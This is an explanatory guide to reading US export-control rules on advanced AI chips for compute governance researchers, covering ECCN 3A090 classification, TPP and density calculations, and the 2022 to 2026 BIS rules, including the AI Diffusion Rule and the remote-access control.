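# Export-control literacy for AI compute governance researchers

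## What export-control literacy is and how a BIS chip rule is read

Export-control literacy is the ability to read US rules on semiconductor exports and work out how they affect the distribution of computing power (compute). A literate reader can find a rule's operative text and follow its cross-references, classify a chip from its published specifications, and estimate how much compute a company or country can still get under the rule. These abilities depend on one another. A forecast of China's chip supply will be too low if its author treats every license requirement as an embargo, and it will start from a wrong input if the author misclassifies a chip.

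Chips became a target of AI policy because developers train and run advanced models on large numbers of specialized processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Very few companies can make these processors, and because they are physical goods, governments can count them and stop them at a border much more easily than software or ideas. Compute governance is the use of control over this hardware, or knowledge about it, to shape who can develop and run advanced AI. The US government gives a military reason for its controls. In the preamble to its revised chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools, and that China wants the chips for that purpose.

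The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorizes the President to regulate exports and directs Commerce to carry out most of the work, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain the Commerce Control List of controlled items. Each new chip rule amends the EAR.

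Four American research organizations appear often in public analysis of these rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defense and national security policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), also in Washington, works on science, technology and innovation policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University. RAND is a large nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government.

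Few people find the rules easy to read. After the first chip controls of October 2022, one commenter told BIS that only a small group with expertise in both the EAR and semiconductors could fully understand them, and that other firms would either break the rules unknowingly or give up legal trade out of caution. BIS disagreed, but a year later it rewrote the main chip entry to simplify the calculations.

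### The order of reading

According to *Steps for Using the EAR*, which BIS publishes as part of the regulations, an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A researcher can consider these facts in the same order, starting with whether US law covers the item.

An item that leaves the United States is almost always "subject to the EAR". The main exceptions are items under another agency's exclusive jurisdiction and most published software and technology. US-origin goods stay subject to the EAR after they leave, so BIS also controls reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of end user or end use within one foreign country). Foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content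 or fall under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on such technology or software.

The foreign direct product rule can reach almost any advanced AI chip because advanced chip plants everywhere use American tools and design software. For example, it can cover an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor from 2022 that is made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS wrote a version of the rule specifically for advanced computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that version's worldwide scope when it revised the regulations in November 2026.

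The next step is to classify the item. Every entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips and 3A090.b a less powerful class, with the boundaries set mainly by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing speed. Computers that contain these chips have their own entry, 4A090, and paragraphs ending in ".z" cover other products that contain them, so an H100 is still controlled when it is installed in a server. Exporters classify their own goods, though BIS will classify an item on request. An exporter who gets the number wrong is responsible for the mistake and still needs whatever license the correct number requires.

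The reader then matches the classification with the transaction. For most ECCNs, this means looking up the destination in the Country Chart, a table where an "X" means the export needs a license. The main requirement for 3A090 chips is instead in the text of § 742.6. Much of it depends on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The list follows State Department decisions and changes from time to time. BIS removed Cambodia in 2026, after the State Department changed its own regulations in November 2025.

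A license requirement can depend on more than a chip's destination. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions, and seven of them concern conduct, such as supplying a prohibited end user or supporting weapons proliferation. These seven apply to everything subject to the EAR, including goods that no ECCN lists. An end-use control can therefore require a license for a chip going to a country where it would otherwise need none. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's November rule, added such a control for chips going to data centers that will supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

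If a license requirement applies, the reader checks for a license exception, a standing authorization to export without an individual license under stated conditions. In 2023, BIS created one for some AI chips, called Notified Advanced Computing, but it excludes 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centers, such as the H100. Exceptions are also generally unavailable when the license requirement comes from one of the conduct prohibitions.

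The last step is to read the license review policy, the standard BIS uses to judge applications. A license requirement is not itself a ban, and its effect depends on this policy. Under a presumption of approval, most applicants can expect a license. Under case-by-case review the outcome is open, and under a presumption of denial the requirement comes close to a ban in practice. BIS can change the policy without changing the license requirement. In a rule published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China, and estimated that exporters would file 100 more applications a year as a result. That figure doesn't cover how many applications BIS will approve or for how many chips, which researchers have to estimate from other evidence.

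### One chip, three buyers

Suppose an exporter wants to sell H100s to a buyer in Shanghai that has no military ties and appears on none of BIS's lists of restricted parties. The chip is subject to the EAR and falls under 3A090.a. China is in D:5, so the destination triggers a license requirement, and no exception fits. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the exporter supplies a long set of certifications. The main version of the H100 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so BIS keeps the presumption of denial if the exporter ships the same chip to Shanghai directly from Taiwan. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule lists no change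 to this policy.

As of December 2026, selling the same chip to an independent company in Germany requires no license. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement now applies to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries of national security, missile and arms-embargo concern, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Germany is in none of these. A few weeks earlier, the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement, introduced in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, although BIS had had a policy of not enforcing it since May 2025. Whether the German sale needs a license also depends on the other facts of the sale. The exporter needs one if it knows that the buyer will pass the chips on to a Chinese company, or run them in a data center that rents a large volume of compute to one.

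If the buyer is instead the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the exporter needs a license even though the destination is the same. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, the requirement has depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of the buyer's own location. BIS described the requirement as current in its November 2026 rule. BIS reviews these license applications under a presumption of denial, so, oddly, a subsidiary in Munich faces a stricter standard than its parent in Shanghai for an H100 leaving the United States. To capture both the license requirement and the difference in review, a model needs to include the buyer's location and its parent's headquarters.

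If the Chinese parent is on one of BIS's restricted-party lists, the analysis could also depend on whether a 2025 BIS rule is suspended on the day of the sale. The rule extended controls on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS then suspended it for a year, until November 9, 2026, unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Which texts bind

A chip rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, as a long preamble followed by a shorter set of amendments. The amendments change the EAR and have the force of law. They usually begin after a sentence stating that parts of the Code of Federal Regulations are "amended as follows". The preamble gives BIS's reasons and its answers to public comments, so it is good evidence of what BIS meant, but it does not change the EAR.

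The two can differ. In the summary of the January 2026 rule, BIS limits the new review policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The amendments contain no such cutoff date. They set the limits on TPP and bandwidth and require certifications, including figures on US shipments. A chip that went on sale in March 2026 would fail the test in the summary and could pass the one in the regulation. Someone forecasting future sales to China needs to know which text the number came from. (Vocabulary can also trip up a search. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in the November 2026 rule where earlier rules have "AI".)

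Most of the major chip controls have been interim final rules. The name misleads newcomers, because such a rule is law from its effective date, while the agency is still collecting comments. The November 2026 rule took effect when it was published on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. ECRA allows BIS to skip the usual step of proposing a rule first. BIS justifies doing so by arguing that warning gives buyers time to stockpile. It wrote that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese firms acquire key chipmaking equipment and parts for future supercomputers. Interim rules are still likely to be revised. BIS received 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule and changed the chip controls substantially a year later.

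Guidance, FAQs and advisory opinions explain how BIS interprets its regulations. They cannot add a license requirement that the EAR lack, but companies base plans on them, sometimes for many years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not freely buy, until BIS narrowed this access in November 2026. Those opinions mattered as much as many of the formal rules for estimating China's access to compute.

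BIS can also require a single company to get a license for particular exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without publication. In the best-known example, Commerce told the AI developer Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off all access to the two newest models late that day. S&P Global (2026) reported that the government partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that such letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license decisions involve.

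Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the government does not publish these letters and that they often come before broader public rules. This secrecy is the main difficulty for researchers, because a study based only on the Federal Register may date a restriction too late or miss it.

A press release has the least legal weight, though it can change behavior immediately. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, though many readers had assumed it was gone, because Commerce had not completed the rulemaking needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded, over Commerce's objection, that the announcement was itself a "rule" that the department should have submitted to Congress. An alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, describes industry-wide confusion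 over how far the pause went, and warns that companies may have unintentionally violated the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers, which BIS never paused.

BIS's release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only the remote-access control. The rule itself also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

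## October 2022 to 2024: performance thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

BIS released the first US control on AI chips on October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created the entry 3A090, which covered only chips with both a processing score of 4,800 or more and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. The score was the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Exporters needed a license to send such a chip to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

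Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting.

Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, barely met both conditions. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives its speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia had a substitute for Chinese customers, the A800. A Chinese distributor's specifications, cited in a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, listed its link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters that buyers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit. This mattered because BIS's test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher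 speed.

Nvidia then made the same change to the much faster H100. The resulting H800 had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for both chips, which gives each a processing score of 15,832, more than three times the performance threshold. Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China without a license because the rule covered only chips that met both the performance and link-speed conditions. Under a rule like this, a designer can choose to miss whichever condition affects customers least.

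DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s despite their slower links, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It avoided tensor parallelism, a method that splits individual matrix calculations across chips and so puts heavy traffic on the links. It also gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost capacity. The slower links therefore required extra engineering and hardware, but they did not prevent a capable developer from training a large model.

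BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023. It wrote in the preamble that it had learned that chips outside the original control could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The preamble could mislead readers about this change, because BIS also wrote there, in reply to a comment, that it was keeping the link-speed parameter in the revised entry. The amended text of 3A090 contains no such parameter, and BIS's summary, *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), revised after the new rule came out, lists "interconnect bandwidth" as removed. The A800 and H800 came under control when the amended text took effect on November 17, 2023.

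### Calculating TPP and performance density

Commenters had complained that nobody could tell what counted as an "operation" in the 2022 score. BIS replaced it with Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the operation as two arithmetic operations that the hardware performs together. Manufacturers count it as two on their datasheets, and BIS put the 2 in the formula to match. A published figure in TOPS or FLOPS therefore already includes the factor of two and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. Doubling it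 again would put the A100 at 9,984 instead of 4,992.

The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. In 2022 BIS had counted outputs as well as inputs. Nvidia's matrix units can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so the 2022 rule, read literally, would have made the A100's operations 32 bits long and doubled its score. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the values calculated for each.

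TPP also uses speeds for dense matrices. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, and manufacturers often advertise this higher "sparse" speed. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives the H100 NVL's 16-bit speed as 835 trillion operations per second for dense matrices and 1,671 trillion for sparse ones. The dense speed gives a TPP of 13,360. The sparse speed would give 26,736, which is over the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 review policy for China.

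Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a piece of processed silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. BIS counts the area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are typical of manufacturing processes at 16 nanometers or below. According to CSET, a BIS official explained in November 2023 that the whole logic die counts, including its built-in caches, but separate memory stacks do not. Switching off part of a die therefore lowers performance density, because TPP falls while the area stays the same.

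Both measures apply to the largest integrated unit, up to a circuit board. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2 is outside the control. If a company permanently mounts two of these chips on one board, the density is still 2 but the TPP is 4,000, so the board falls under 3A090.b.

### What 3A090 covers

The 2023 rule has four branches, and a data-center chip that fits any of them is under control:

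| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

BIS added density limits to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip's performance by combining many smaller ones. The limits make this workaround expensive. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800 avoids control only if its density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon, more than three and a half times the area of an H100. The workaround is still possible with chips below a TPP of 1,600, because 3A090 sets no density limit for them. Ten chips just under that threshold would have slightly more total TPP than one H100, although the buyer would have to connect and power all ten.

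The threshold also depends on how a chip is designed and marketed. If a company neither designs nor markets a chip for data centers, 3A090 applies only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the chip's performance density. BIS included this exclusion so that the lower thresholds would not catch more and more gaming chips as they improved. CSET expected BIS and compliance lawyers to check whether a chip has data-center features, such as a socket for high-speed connections, and how the company describes it in press releases and datasheets. A researcher classifying a chip with a TPP of 3,000 may therefore need to check both.

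Exporters can use the Notified Advanced Computing exception for gaming chips with a total processing performance above 4,800, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, and for data-center chips in 3A090.b. For shipments to China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS in advance. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead under the exception. The exception never covers military buyers or uses.

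### Classifying the A100, H100 and H20

The A100 performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is over 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a.1. Patel and Singh give a die area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, just over the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a.2. With the same die area, a slightly slower A100 with a TPP of 4,900 would still have met both tests, but one with a TPP of 4,700 would have met neither and fallen under 3A090.b instead.

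The H100 is well above the TPP thresholds. At 8 bits, its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, Patel and Singh's rounded figure of about 990 trillion operations gives 15,840, which differs only because of rounding. With a die of 814 square millimeters, its performance density is about 19.4. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H100 at almost ten times the TPP threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 in 3A090.a.2. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a.1.

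Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, using the same Hopper generation as the H100. Liu lists 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the minimum for 3A090.b.1. The chip could still fall under 3A090.b.2, which starts at a TPP of 1,600, if its density were 3.2 or more. Assuming the H20 uses the H100's 814-square-millimeter die, its density is 2.91, so 3A090.b.2 does not cover it either. The die would have to be 740 square millimeters or smaller for the density to reach 3.2, so the result does not depend much on this assumption.

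| Chip | TPP | Density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Not covered (slower links) | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Not covered (slower links) | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Not covered | Not covered |

On a die of this size, density reaches 3.2 only at a TPP of about 2,600, so the TPP limit of 2,400 was the one that constrained Nvidia. The H20's TPP is almost 99% of that limit. If a reader mistakenly used a sparse speed of twice the dense one, the H20 would appear to have a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, and to fall under 3A090.b.

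A chip outside 3A090 may still have an ECCN. The H20's speed puts it in 3A991.p, a broad entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. BIS controls that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an ordinary commercial buyer in China could get an H20 without a license until BIS specifically required one in 2025.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate but not how fast it can fetch data from its memory. The 2022 test also left out memory speed, because BIS excluded connections to volatile memory from the link-speed limit. The omission matters most for inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

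A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and Singh explain that for each new token, the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory and uses them only briefly. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for much of this phase, and the speed of the answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

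Here the H20 is better than the H100. Liu's datasheet figures give it 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. A standard estimate of a chip's maximum useful speed takes the lower of two numbers: its peak calculating speed, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations the task performs on each byte it reads. In Liu's example, a large DeepSeek model generating text for 64 requests at once performs about 11 operations per byte. The results are:

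- H20: 4.0 × 11 = 44 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 296 trillion
- H100: 3.35 × 11 = 37 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 1,979 trillion

In both cases memory bandwidth sets the limit, and the H20 is about 19% faster. It keeps an advantage until a task needs roughly 88 operations per byte. For tasks that keep the arithmetic units fully busy, as training usually does, the H100 is 6.7 times faster. These figures are theoretical ceilings that ignore communication time between chips. Liu's tests on a production cluster of 16 H20s running a DeepSeek model reached 81% of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89% of the calculating speed, so the datasheets are a reasonable guide.

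Whether BIS made a mistake here depends on the rule's purpose. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had revised the parameters to ensure they covered chips for AI training, and TPP is a good measure for that purpose. IFP argues that inference has strategic value of its own, since more of it lets a country serve more users, run more capable AI agents and give models more time to reason. On that view, BIS allowed China to buy a chip with one of the most valuable capabilities intact. Processing speed has also been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double, so memory is increasingly likely to limit a chip's performance in practice.

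BIS responded in part in December 2024 by controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in an advanced AI chip. The control made it harder for Chinese companies to buy HBM for their own processors, and IFP considers China's limited ability to make HBM one of the main constraints on its chip output. The control did not stop sales of the H20, which came with its memory already installed. The January 2026 policy that covers the H200 does limit the memory bandwidth of complete chips, as well as their TPP.

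### CSET's reading of the 2023 update

In late 2023 CSET published an explainer that remains a good model of how to read a chip rule. CSET checked more than 100 chips against the TPP, density and data-center criteria, and published a selection in a table with links to its sources. Where it could not find a die area, it said so and left the density blank. Readers could therefore check each classification and see which ones were incomplete.

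The explainer is especially useful on why BIS combined these criteria. CSET reasoned that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 to catch weaker data-center chips, but that this alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products. The density and data-center criteria exclude most of those. CSET used words such as "likely" to mark this as inference, because BIS had not explained its thinking in those terms. CSET also noted that a bare die can have a higher TPP than the chip made from it, since manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging, so a product's classification could change between the factory and the customer.

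The 2022 rule had applied to China and Macau, and the update added 43 countries that BIS considered diversion risks. CSET worked out that Israel and Cyprus were exempt, even though both appear in the restricted country groups, because they also appear in a group of friendlier countries. In CSET's example, an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably be refused an H100, while a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud there would probably get one.

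CSET wrote the table for people who needed to understand the policy, and warned exporters that it was "not a compliance tool". For simplicity, the table calls the notification process for less powerful chips an "expedited license", although legally it is a license exception. A researcher who took the phrase literally might look for these sales in BIS's licensing statistics and not find them.

The authors also pointed out that the update still let Chinese companies rent controlled chips through the cloud. They expected BIS to take up the issue within about a year, but it took three years.

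## 2025 and 2026: country caps, China licenses and remote access

The controls of 2022 and 2023 depended on what a chip could do and whether its buyer had ties to China or another restricted country. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also limited how much compute most countries could receive. The rule required a license to send the most powerful chips to any buyer in any country. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts the series of chip rules, including this one, that BIS issued around the change of administration.

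BIS argued that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally with strong controls, and that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also accepted that foreign companies needed many chips for the benefits of AI to spread, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad. The rule therefore combined a worldwide license requirement with several ways to export without a license.

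### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced few limits. D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Poland, Singapore and Brazil, fell into a middle group subject to the country caps.

BIS set the caps in TPP, so a reader has to convert them into chip counts. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia rates its newer B300 at up to 15,000 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of up to 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

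| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Low-volume exception, each buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 |

Purchases under the low-volume exception did not count against the country cap, so a model that treated the cap as a ceiling on national compute would have been wrong. Thirty buyers using their full allowance for one year could have imported about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's three-year cap.

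BIS could also approve a data center operator as a "validated end user", which could then receive chips without individual licenses if it met security conditions. A company from the partner group could get one approval for most of the world, provided it kept at least 75% of its controlled compute inside that group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. Other companies could apply country by country, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. That limit was more than six times the cap for a whole country, so operators had a strong reason to accept American security terms.

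The rule also created ECCN 4E091, which controls the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS reasoned that weights are valuable because a model's architecture is often public or easy to reconstruct, while training is expensive. A country could have reached the 10²⁶ threshold in roughly two months with the 49,900 H100s its cap allowed. This assumes a single cluster running at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second each, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total.

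Critics objected that fixed caps would soon be out of date. BIS's preamble supports this objection, since it describes leading developers increasing the scale of their models "by several multiples each year". If the largest clusters triple in size annually, a cap equal to half the largest cluster in 2025 would equal an eighteenth of the largest in 2027. The rule partly addressed this. The country caps ran only to 2027, the limits for validated operators rose every quarter, and the weights control exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so that threshold could move without a new rule. But BIS would have needed a new rule to change the country caps, and it never issued one.

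### What happened in May 2025

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15 as the general compliance date. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many readers took this for a repeal, but the text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, until the rule of November 19, 2026 removed most of it.

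Treating the announcement as a repeal also obscures which provisions survived, including the 2023 license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent. According to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, from § 744.23 to § 742.6, next to the new worldwide requirement. Anyone who assumed that everything the rule had added to § 742.6 was gone would have wrongly dismissed this older control too. BIS's 2026 guidance addressed this mistake, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

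In November 2026, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception for advanced chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

| Provision | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement | In the EAR, no enforcement | Removed |
| Control on closed model weights (4E091) | In the EAR, no enforcement | Removed |
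| License requirement for Chinese-owned buyers | In force | In force |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule | In the EAR | Kept |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | In the EAR | Kept |

Researchers describing the law in this period should include the country caps, but those estimating chip flows should leave them out because exporters expected no penalty for exceeding them.

### The H20 letter

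In April 2025 BIS stopped sales of the H20 to China by letter, without amending 3A090. Nvidia told investors that officials had notified it of the new license requirement on April 9. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. TPP does not measure either property.

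The H20's classification had not changed, so someone relying on the Commerce Control List would have classified the chip correctly but been wrong about whether Nvidia could ship it. The public learned of the requirement quickly because Nvidia has to tell shareholders about large losses. A private company that receives such a letter may have no reason to disclose it.

BIS's June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied the same method to AI models while 4E091 was still in the EAR but not enforced. BIS has since removed 4E091, which leaves no entry for model weights, but exports of a particular model may still be controlled.

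### The January 2026 policy for China

BIS moved in the other direction in January 2026, when it opened a path for sales of the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below both the TPP limit of 21,000 and the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The notice in the Federal Register gives the H200 and the MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, as examples. Manufacturers' specifications confirm both:

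| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 | Under both limits |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 6,000 | Under both limits |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 8,000 | Over both limits |

The MI325X is only 81 below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the number with that chip in mind.

Even if a chip passes the technical test, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. A sample from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS therefore required information about remote users ten months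 before it controlled remote access abroad.

The condition with the clearest effect on volume is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of that product for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers for use at home, up to 500,000 could go to China. Three consequences are easy to miss:

- H200s that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia do not raise the ceiling, because they are not for use in the United States.
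- The ceiling stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.
- A chip made only for China cannot qualify. The H800 passes both technical tests, but half of zero American shipments is zero.

The more favorable review covers only exports from the United States, so a seller who wants it has to bring chips made in Taiwan to the United States first, where the laboratory tests them. Reexports and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. BIS also had to amend § 744.23, which separately controls chips for Chinese supercomputers and has its own review standard. If BIS had changed only § 742.6, a large H200 cluster could have passed under that section but faced a stricter standard under § 744.23.

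The 50% ceiling does not predict sales. ECRA keeps individual license applications confidential, so figures for the H200 come mostly from company statements and the press. These figures may refer to chips applied for, licensed, ordered or delivered. The counts can differ widely because BIS may license fewer chips than a company requests, and the Chinese government may discourage purchases that BIS has approved, as it did with the H20 in 2025. Researchers need to know which stage a sales figure describes before using it.

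### Renting chips abroad

All these rules applied to the movement of chips. A Chinese company could rent time on H100s in Malaysia without moving any chips, and under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions the computing service itself was not subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a similar BIS position on software, under which a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server was not an export if the customer could not download it.

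The November 2026 rule leaves much of that reasoning in place. It adds § 744.24, an end-use control on the chips that supply the service. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

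The control applies only when there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a data center in Virginia that rents chips bought in the United States to a Chinese customer. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers".

The threshold converts as follows:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips, or 25 eight-chip servers

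A reader who mistakenly used the B300's 8-bit speed, which is the right one for the H100, would get a TPP of about 40,000 and a threshold of 300 chips. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 had a combined TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the TPP threshold. A developer renting just under the limit could in principle repeat that training run, but it would take about 2.7 times as long.

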